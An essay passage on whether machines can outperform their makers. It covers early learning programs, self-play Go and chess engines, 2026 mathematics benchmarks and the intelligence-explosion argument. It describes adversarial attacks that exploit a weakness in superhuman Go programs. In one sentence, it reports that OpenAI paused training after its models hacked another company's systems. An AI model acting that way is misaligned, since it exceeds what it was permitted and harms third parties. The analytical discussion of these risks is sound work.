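Each f is a feature of the position, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a winning trick can use it repeatedly. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, looks for weights that better separate the wins from the losses, and plays on with those. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours such programs were markedly better than the people who wrote them.

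Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the best-known of these programs. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that it could learn to play better than he did in only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but didn't tell it how much each feature counted, or even whether it was good or bad.

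Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion in a reply published in Science in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints part of it. He insists that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he says, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

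The two men hardly disagreed about the facts. A program with 16 features and 32 possible values for each weight has 32¹⁶, or about 10²⁴, possible sets of weights. The programmer puts in a procedure for choosing among them, and the program makes a choice that the programmer could not have made. If "put in" means only that the output follows from the instructions, Samuel is right about any program that runs without outside data or chance. But it may also mean that the programmer already had the knowledge. Only that claim would keep a program from surpassing its author, and Samuel's own experiment refutes it.

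Samuel cared more about whether machines had a will than about how skilled they were. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune magazine article (Burck, 1964), he accepts that the program consistently beats him, but he attributes this to its memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it makes a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. That is a fair description, but a person who would need years to find a move can't use it in a game. In comments on an early paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that computers had far exceeded what Wiener expected of them in the early 1950s, but he still denied that they had any independent will or purpose.

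The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Burck also interviewed, answered the choice between magic and illusion by arguing that people are no more and no less determinate than computers, because genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterward. On this view, if a machine deserves no credit for results that follow from earlier causes, people don't either. The program's wins can be counted whether or not one accepts this view of the will.

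According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a single win by the program in 1962, against a player named Robert Nealey, left the false impression that computers had solved checkers. But the program only had to beat Samuel to be a counterexample to the principle that a program can't surpass its author.

### Ashby's chess player

In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine can outplay its designer if the designer gives it a source of random variation and a way to select what works. The random source produces ways of playing that would never have occurred to the designer. Nearly all are bad. The machine tries them, drops those that lose, and makes further changes to those that win. The designer has to know the rules, which determine who has won, but not how to win.

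An example with invented figures shows how the method can work. A machine's style of play depends on 100 yes-or-no settings, and its designer doesn't know which values are best. Guessing all of them at once would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But if each setting has its own small effect, the machine can change one at a time and keep the change if it wins more often. It takes roughly 400 games to distinguish an improvement from winning 50 per cent of games to winning 55 per cent from luck, so the machine needs about 40,000 games for all 100 settings. That takes 11 hours at one second a game, whereas a designer testing the settings by hand at four games a day would need 27 years.

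Almost all of this success depends on each setting helping on its own. If the settings helped only in the right combination, the machine would be back to one chance in 10³⁰. Natural selection fails on Valiant's odd-or-even rule for the same reason, since a near miss does no better than a guess. Chess is easier because a player who learns only to protect the queen already loses less often.

According to an editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's later article on amplifying intelligence (1956), generating moves or answers is easy but selecting the right ones is hard, so a program that does the selecting amplifies our own power of selection. To the extent that intelligence consists of selection, a machine can have more of it than its designer. This works best where success is easy to judge, as in games. A designer who picked the best of a machine's novels by taste could get only novels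 whose quality he could recognize, though they might still be far better than any he could write.

Turing had proposed a less blind version of the method two years before Ashby's chess paper. He thought a machine able to pass his test would need about a billion binary digits of program and data. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Evolution can succeed without understanding, but Turing expected the experimenter to be faster, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably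 think of a change that will cure it.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Ashby's machine changes its own settings but doesn't build anything. In lectures in the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether machines could build machines more complicated than themselves. Living things have reproduced for billions of years, and some of them have become far more complicated. Experience in factories suggests that machines can't do the same, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another also seems to need a complete plan of the product plus the equipment to carry it out, which would always make the parent more complicated than its offspring. If each generation were 10 per cent simpler than the last, less than half the original complexity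 would remain after seven generations.

Von Neumann's solution was to keep the plan separate from the machinery. His automaton has three working parts and a description, which one can picture as a long tape:

- A is a constructor that can build any machine from a description of it, if it has enough raw parts.
- B copies descriptions.
- C is a controller. It makes A build the machine on the tape and B copy the tape, and then attaches the copy to the new machine.

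If the tape describes A + B + C, the automaton reproduces itself by building a second A + B + C and giving it a copy of the tape. The tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. A follows the tape as instructions, while B simply copies it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

If the tape also describes another device, F, the automaton builds A + B + C + F and attaches a copy of the tape. The parent lacks F, so its offspring has more working machinery than it does and can pass F on. Copying errors can also change the design. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually make the offspring sterile, but an error in the description of F may produce a different F in a machine that can still reproduce.

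Von Neumann concluded that automata below some threshold of complexity can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make more complicated ones without limit. He didn't know exactly where the threshold lies, and he admitted that his notion of complication was vague.

This removes the objection that machines must degenerate, but it doesn't explain where the description of F comes from. Either someone writes it, or copying errors produce it and selection keeps it, as in Ashby's method. A more complicated machine also isn't necessarily abler, because F might be useless.

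Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile, which has a similar threshold. When a neutron enters a small pile, the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it grows until it destroys the pile. Ideas in a mind might likewise die out or multiply. If each idea leads on average to r further ideas and r is less than 1, a single idea produces 1 ÷ (1 − r) ideas, including itself. That makes ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds about 117. Turing thought that most human minds were below the threshold and a few above it, and he asked whether a machine could be above it too. He called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief" and didn't claim that they proved anything.

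### What information theory rules out

Samuel claimed that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. A modern version of this claim relies on two theorems, but neither sets a limit on a machine's skill.

One of them concerns algorithmic complexity. The complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. For a million coin tosses, there is almost never a program much shorter than the list itself. If a program p prints x without any input, then

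K(x) ≤ length of p + c,

where c is a constant that depends on the programming languages but not on x or p. The proof is short. The program p already prints x, so the shortest program that does so can't be longer than p, apart from the cost c of translating p into the language that K uses. A program therefore can't print anything more complex than itself, except by the constant.

A small game shows why this doesn't limit skill. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The best play can be found by working backwards. A player who faces one, two or three counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, and so loses. By the same reasoning, a player who faces any multiple of four loses, so the first player should take one counter and leave 20. Multiples of four don't appear in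 the rules, and many people who know the rules lose the game.

A program can solve checkers in the same way. It first marks as lost every position where the player to move has no legal move. In each later round, it marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When a round changes nothing, all the remaining positions are draws. The program also records the round in which it marked each position, so that a winning player can move towards the end of the game instead of repeating positions.

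| Perfect checkers by working backwards | Size |
|---|---|
| Program, including the rules (3,000 characters) | 24,000 bits |
| Positions | about 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Table with the best move in every position (5 bits each) | 2.5 × 10²¹ bits |
| Algorithmic complexity of the table | at most 24,000 bits + c |
| Time for one round at a billion positions a second | 16,000 years |

The length of the program is a guess, but the conclusion would be the same if it were a hundred times longer. The enormous table has low complexity because a short program prints it. In the sense of this theorem, a programmer who knows the rules therefore has all the information in the table. The programmer may still lose to a ten-year-old, because he or she hasn't done the thousands of years of calculation needed to produce the table. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure for this, which he called logical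 depth. A deep object takes a long time to compute even from its shortest descriptions.

Bad play can even be more complex than perfect play. A player could follow the perfect table except at 1,000 randomly chosen positions, where it makes a losing move. Specifying those positions takes about 60,000 bits, so this player almost always has a higher algorithmic complexity than one that makes no mistakes.

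The other theorem is the data-processing inequality. Let X be something in the world, Y some data about it, and Z whatever a machine calculates from Y without any further access to X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing tells us about another. If a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 look identical, software can turn the blur into a crisp 8, but it can't find out which digit was on the car.

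The rules of checkers completely determine which moves are best, so the machine has all the information it needs and only has to calculate. The inequality does matter where information is missing. A program that has only ever played against itself can't have learned that a certain opponent panics when short of time, and no amount of reasoning will reveal whether a new drug harms the liver if the available data don't settle the question. But people can't get more out of the same data either, so the inequality gives them no advantage over their machines.

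Ashby's method does not conflict with these theorems either. Coin tosses can make a program's output as complex as one likes, but they carry no information about chess. The machine gets its skill by testing random proposals against the rules, and a systematic search through the same proposals would also find the good ones, given enough time.

### Data the makers never saw

Most learning machines also take in data from outside. If a program p works on data d, the bound becomes

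K(x) ≤ length of p + length of d + c,

plus a few bits to mark where the program ends and the data begin. The data can be much longer than the program, and the programmer may never have looked at them.

How much a machine can learn from its makers depends on how they teach it. Turing noted that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can pass on at most about one bit of information with each. At one a minute for eight hours, that is 480 bits a day, about as much as sixty characters of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would need about 2,400 lifetimes to read that much, so such a model can easily know things that none of its developers know.

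People wrote most of those words, however, and it is harder to see how a machine could learn from human writing and go beyond the writers. One way is to cancel out their mistakes. If nine doctors each make the right diagnosis 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. A program that learned to predict the majority's verdict could therefore be more accurate than any of the doctors. But if all nine learned the same mistake from a textbook, the program will learn it too.

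A machine can also combine facts that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white in the cold, tend to have thick blood. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. He had done no experiments, so by the data-processing inequality he added no information about the disease to what was already in print. Still, the idea was new to both groups. A machine that can read all of the medical literature can compare far more pairs of papers than Swanson could.

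The inequality also stops applying once a machine can make its own observations. A program that controls a telescope or a laboratory can collect data that no person has ever seen, so it can learn things that aren't in anything people have written.

### Building without understanding

Even so, people might have to understand intelligence before they can build it. Samuel told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than duplicating the intelligence it is to imitate. He expected programs to design and build more powerful machines one day, but only after people had shown them how, and he concluded that people would stay on top. He allowed for one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted on its own. But he thought too little was known about the brain's connections, and put the chance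 of building a reasonable copy at about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

The article adds that duplicating the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. Its own figures, 10 billion cells with at most 10,000 connections each, give about $1 trillion, a million times less. The total reaches a quintillion only if every cell is connected to every other cell. But the price matters less than the assumption that builders would have to know where each connection goes. Burck himself describes a machine that didn't require this, psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which was an early neural network that strengthened its own connections after successful responses.

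Evolution is already a counterexample, though not one that involves engineers. But engineers can also run searches without understanding what they will find.

AI developers now run such searches routinely. To train a neural network, a program calculates how a slight change in each connection would alter the network's error, then changes every connection a little in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this many thousands or millions of times, and nobody decides what any particular connection is for.

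In a study published in 2023, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 plus 20 makes 7. They then had to work out how it did this. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles with a formula from trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Nobody had programmed the network to use angles. The researchers could do the sums themselves, so the network had not surpassed them, but they had built a working method before they understood it. Larger networks are much harder to analyze, and researchers understand only fragments of how they work.

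Samuel might say that the researchers understood how to train a network, and that he meant this kind of understanding. In that case his claim is probably true of engineers, but it no longer implies that a machine can't surpass them. Someone who understands a training method can use it to produce abilities that nobody has, possibly including the ability to devise better training methods.

Not understanding a machine does make it harder to control. Wiener warned that people may not understand how a machine reaches its conclusions until long after it has finished its task, when it is too late for their criticism to help. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner is bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier.

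## Machines that outperform the people who built them

Programs have been beating their authors at board games since the 1950s, and by 2026 AI systems were settling mathematical questions that no person had answered. Some of these machines search more possibilities than a person can, and some practise against themselves. Others average out the mistakes of many human teachers or train on problems whose answers a computer can check. All of them outperform people at something, but it matters which people they outperform and how much help they had.

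### Search

Samuel trained his checkers program by letting two versions of it compete, and after 8 to 10 hours of machine play it outplayed him. One version, Alpha, adjusted the weights in its scoring formula after each move, so that its immediate score for a position came closer to the score it got by looking several moves ahead. The other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to make it try something different. Even a later version lost to the best players. In 1966 the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, each played it four times and won every game.

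Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, learned very little. Its engineers, with help from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, wrote and tuned a scoring function with about 8,000 features, and special chips applied it to as many as 200 million positions a second. None of the engineers could have beaten Kasparov, who had won his first match against the machine 4 to 2 a year earlier.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score, on average,

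1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent. Deep Blue won the second match by 3½ to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of 58 points. If one of its two wins had been a loss, Kasparov would have won by the same margin, so the match alone was weak evidence that the machine was better.

In 2009 the chess program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires, with a performance rating of about 2,900, above Kasparov's highest rating. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's maximum. By then chess programs no longer relied on speed alone to beat people, because programmers had found much better ways to choose which positions to examine.

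### Self-play

AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by 4 games to 1 in 2016. It had first learned by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games against leading professionals without a loss. DeepMind's own Elo scale rated the larger version at 5,185 and Master at 4,858, a gap that predicts a score of 87 per cent.

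For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search then tries out continuations, spending most of its effort on moves that keep turning out well. The search usually chooses better than the network's first guess, so training pulls the network towards the search's choice and towards the actual result of the game. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training reduces

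error = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where z is the result of the game, v is the result the network predicted, p is the network's probability for a move, and π is the share of the search that went to that move. Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spends 500 of its 800 trials on it. Then π is 62.5 per cent, and training raises p towards that figure. In the next game the search starts from a better guess and can find something better still.

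DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network but played worse.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play and, by playing against itself, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, beating a champion program in each. Against the chess program Stockfish it won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest, a lead of about 100 Elo rating points. Critics complained that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish with poor settings. In a second match of 1,000 games, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 50 points. It examined roughly 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from judging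 positions better.

AlphaZero clearly surpassed its makers in the sense of doing better work, and it learned without human examples. But it needed 44 million games to learn chess, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Chollet would give it little credit for skill that took so much practice. It also had to learn each game separately. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero's general ability lies in its training method, which people designed.

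### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that superhuman Go programs have a weakness. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a strong public program that learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo seemed to treat the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

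Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. People hadn't found the weakness until a second machine exposed it. Still, a person who knows the trick can beat a program that would easily defeat any professional unaware of it.

Repairing the weakness has been hard. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training the program on positions from known attacks, running repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of network. Some of these helped against the old attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. "Superhuman at Go" therefore describes how these programs perform against normal play. A program that learns through self-play trains mostly on positions that its own style produces, and it can still play badly in others.

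### Better than every teacher

A program can also surpass its human teachers by imitating them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) trained networks only to predict the next move in records of human chess games. They capped the players' ratings at 1,000 for one network, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. With the right setting, the first two networks played at about 1,500. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead means the first network should score about 95 per cent against the best players it learned from.

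The setting, called temperature, controls how often the network picks a move other than its most probable one. The network learns how often its teachers, on average, play each move. If it chose moves at random in those proportions, its expected result in any position would be the average of theirs, so it couldn't do better than the best of them. At a temperature T below 1, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Here is an invented position where half the players find the right move.

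| Move | Share of players (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right move | 50% | 66% | 99.4% |
| One mistake | 30% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Another mistake | 20% | 11% | 0.01% |

In effect the players vote, like the nine doctors whose majority was right more often than any one of them. Voting cancels out only mistakes that differ from player to player, so the method depends on variety. Zhang and colleagues think their third network, whose data included players rated up to 1,500, failed to surpass those players because the data lacked variety.

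These networks surpassed everyone they had learned from, but only in reliability. Voting can't produce a good move that most of the teachers would reject, and a rating of 1,500 is still that of an ordinary club player. The experiment shows that a machine can become better than the best of its teachers by imitating them. To become much better, it needs some other source of correction.

### Answers that a computer can check

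In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can provide this correction. A language model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to show the model a solution. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training of this kind had raised a model's score on a hard American school competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The method needs some successes to start with, because if every attempt fails, training has nothing to reinforce.

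FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's early report, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, gives the record as 13 per cent, set by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 per cent, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98 per cent for the model of that name.

Part of the last jump came from corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that corrected 12 problems in this tier and removed 7, leaving 43. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, even a flawless solver would have scored only 62 per cent on the original 50. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the older set, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of the others,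 according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The test checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach without a proof. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone accepts AI solutions to two of his problems but says they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The test's problems come from most of the major branches of modern mathematics, and few if any mathematicians could do well on all of them. Astra has therefore probably surpassed every individual mathematician on this test, but not mathematicians as a group, because they already knew the answers.

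### Questions nobody had answered

Open problems are a harder test. In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao criticized the evidence that AI can solve them. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, and they often don't disclose how much a solution cost or how much guidance mathematicians gave. Part of the answer may also exist in papers the model had access to.

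Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to remove these doubts in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and no human help. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

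An early version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5 in all, at a total cost of over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

One of the five, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution cost $405 and took 27 hours.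 A second successful attempt cost $1,384, and two others failed.

Working alone, Astra solved this problem, which no mathematician had done in 95 years. It had an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers, but none contained the answer. This comes closer to surpassing humanity than winning at chess does, but Astra has done it on only a few problems. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the test measures solving problems, not finding them, and that in much mathematical research, finding the right question is harder than answering it.

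Progress since then has been fast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI earlier that month.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, two organizations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof was correct.

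Such a certificate is strong evidence. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must also check that the statement matches the real problem. The two organizations certified the statement as well. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers vastly more important.

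The proof is a weaker example of a machine working alone than the Erdős results. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude through repeated attempts, and Claude supplied steps in areas where he wasn't an expert. He writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end. Together they surpassed everyone who had tried before, but nobody knows whether Claude could have done it without him, or with a less expert partner. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

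By contrast, nearly all the results that OpenAI released on 6 October came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. They included proofs of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. But some of OpenAI's other claims still await independent checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes two of them:

- On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical structure. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.
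- In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

### Unfamiliar games

A machine could be excellent at mathematics and still learn slowly. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns, using small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores, because the result depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

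| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter, which uses features designed by OpenAI, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Memory evidently mattered far more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as many did after the launch, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

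The right figure for comparing one company's model with another's is 62.7 per cent, but the comparison with people is less clear. Human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter may be closer to the conditions they had.

ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. Excluding people who failed to finish a level makes the human standard stricter, but it still reflects a typical person rather than an expert at puzzles.

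This is the closest any of these machines has come to surpassing people by Chollet's definition, which counts both experience and prior knowledge against a system. The test measures experience, and Astra needed less of it than most people did. It can't measure how much useful knowledge Astra brought from its training, which may include many games. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

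### Research without an answer key

AI agents do much worse on problems whose answers can't be checked automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers graded the work and found no substantial progress on the questions.

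Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since the July test, but the result fits with the others. A program that plays Go or proves theorems gets clear feedback on every attempt, both in training and in use, but an agent gets none when it has to decide which experiment would be informative or whether a result is interesting. This matters for Kurzweil's expectation that machines will take over the design of their successors, because AI research requires both kinds of work.

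### Learning from the machine

If people can learn what a machine has discovered, its lead may shrink. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that rarely appear in human games. They kept only those that another program could learn from examples, then tested four grandmasters. The players first solved positions that involved the ideas, then saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally solved new positions of the same kind. All four did better in the last round than in the first. With so few players and no control group, practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

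Go provides evidence on a larger scale. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions barely changed for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also began to make more moves that no one had tried before. But they are still far weaker than the programs, so they have learned only part of what makes the programs strong.

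Mathematicians are now in a similar position. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that they know it is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Understanding it could take months or years. The earlier OpenAI proof of the weaker result combined many familiar ideas in a new way, but Keating's first impression is that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients". Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon, which would give people an explanation of the result.

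### From single domains to all of them

Machines now surpass people in individual domains, however we define intelligence. A person who loses every game of chess to a phone is worse at chess than the phone. Whether one machine will surpass people in every domain is a separate question.

AlphaZero offers little support for the further claim, because its chess network was useless at Go. Astra offers more, since a single model solved open problems in mathematics and learned unfamiliar games. But in both cases researchers chose tasks that a computer can score, partly because such tasks make good tests and partly because machines can train on them. Success at these tasks is a poor guide to how machines will do at raising a child, running a hospital or deciding which research is worth doing, where results may take years to judge and people may disagree about them.

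## Whether machines will exceed human intelligence overall

Victories in single domains don't establish Step 6 of Kurzweil's argument, the forecast that machines will soon overtake people. But AI research may matter more than other domains, because a machine that was very good at it could help build machines that were good at everything else, and those could help build even better ones. Most arguments that machines will overtake people quickly depend on this loop, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and on how much each improvement helps with the next.

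### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German wartime codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

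This conclusion depends on how large each improvement is. Suppose the best engineers can build machines up to level 110 on some scale of ability, and one of these machines designs better than they do. It can presumably build something above 110, but the result might reach only 110.1, and the next machine might add even less. Good also compares the machine with any one person, whereas thousands of people build such machines. To take over their work, a machine would have to match a whole organization, though running many copies of it might be enough.

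I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on a date.

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers divides Good's argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
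3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a report for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers consistently refused to define these terms. The published paper does define them, but by their places on a single scale. Anyone who doubts that such a scale exists can take AI++ to mean a machine far ahead of people in every domain that matters.

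Each premise holds only if there are no defeaters, Chalmers's term for things such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem for the argument is that human life may end long before such machines exist. Milder defeaters were already present in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace in September, and that OpenAI had paused some training after its models hacked another company's systems.

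Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, extending it produces AI+. But people could also reach human-level AI by a method that isn't extendible.

| Method | Why it might stop at human level | What might extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Having children | Parents can't get a cleverer child by trying harder | Changing the genes, which is a different method |
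| Copying a human brain | A perfect copy is exactly as intelligent as the original | Faster hardware, or knowing the brain well enough to redesign it |
| Imitating human writing | A perfect imitation of people writes what people would write | Tests of success that don't depend on human examples |
| Simulated evolution | The tests may become too easy to separate good candidates from better ones | Harder tests and more computing power |

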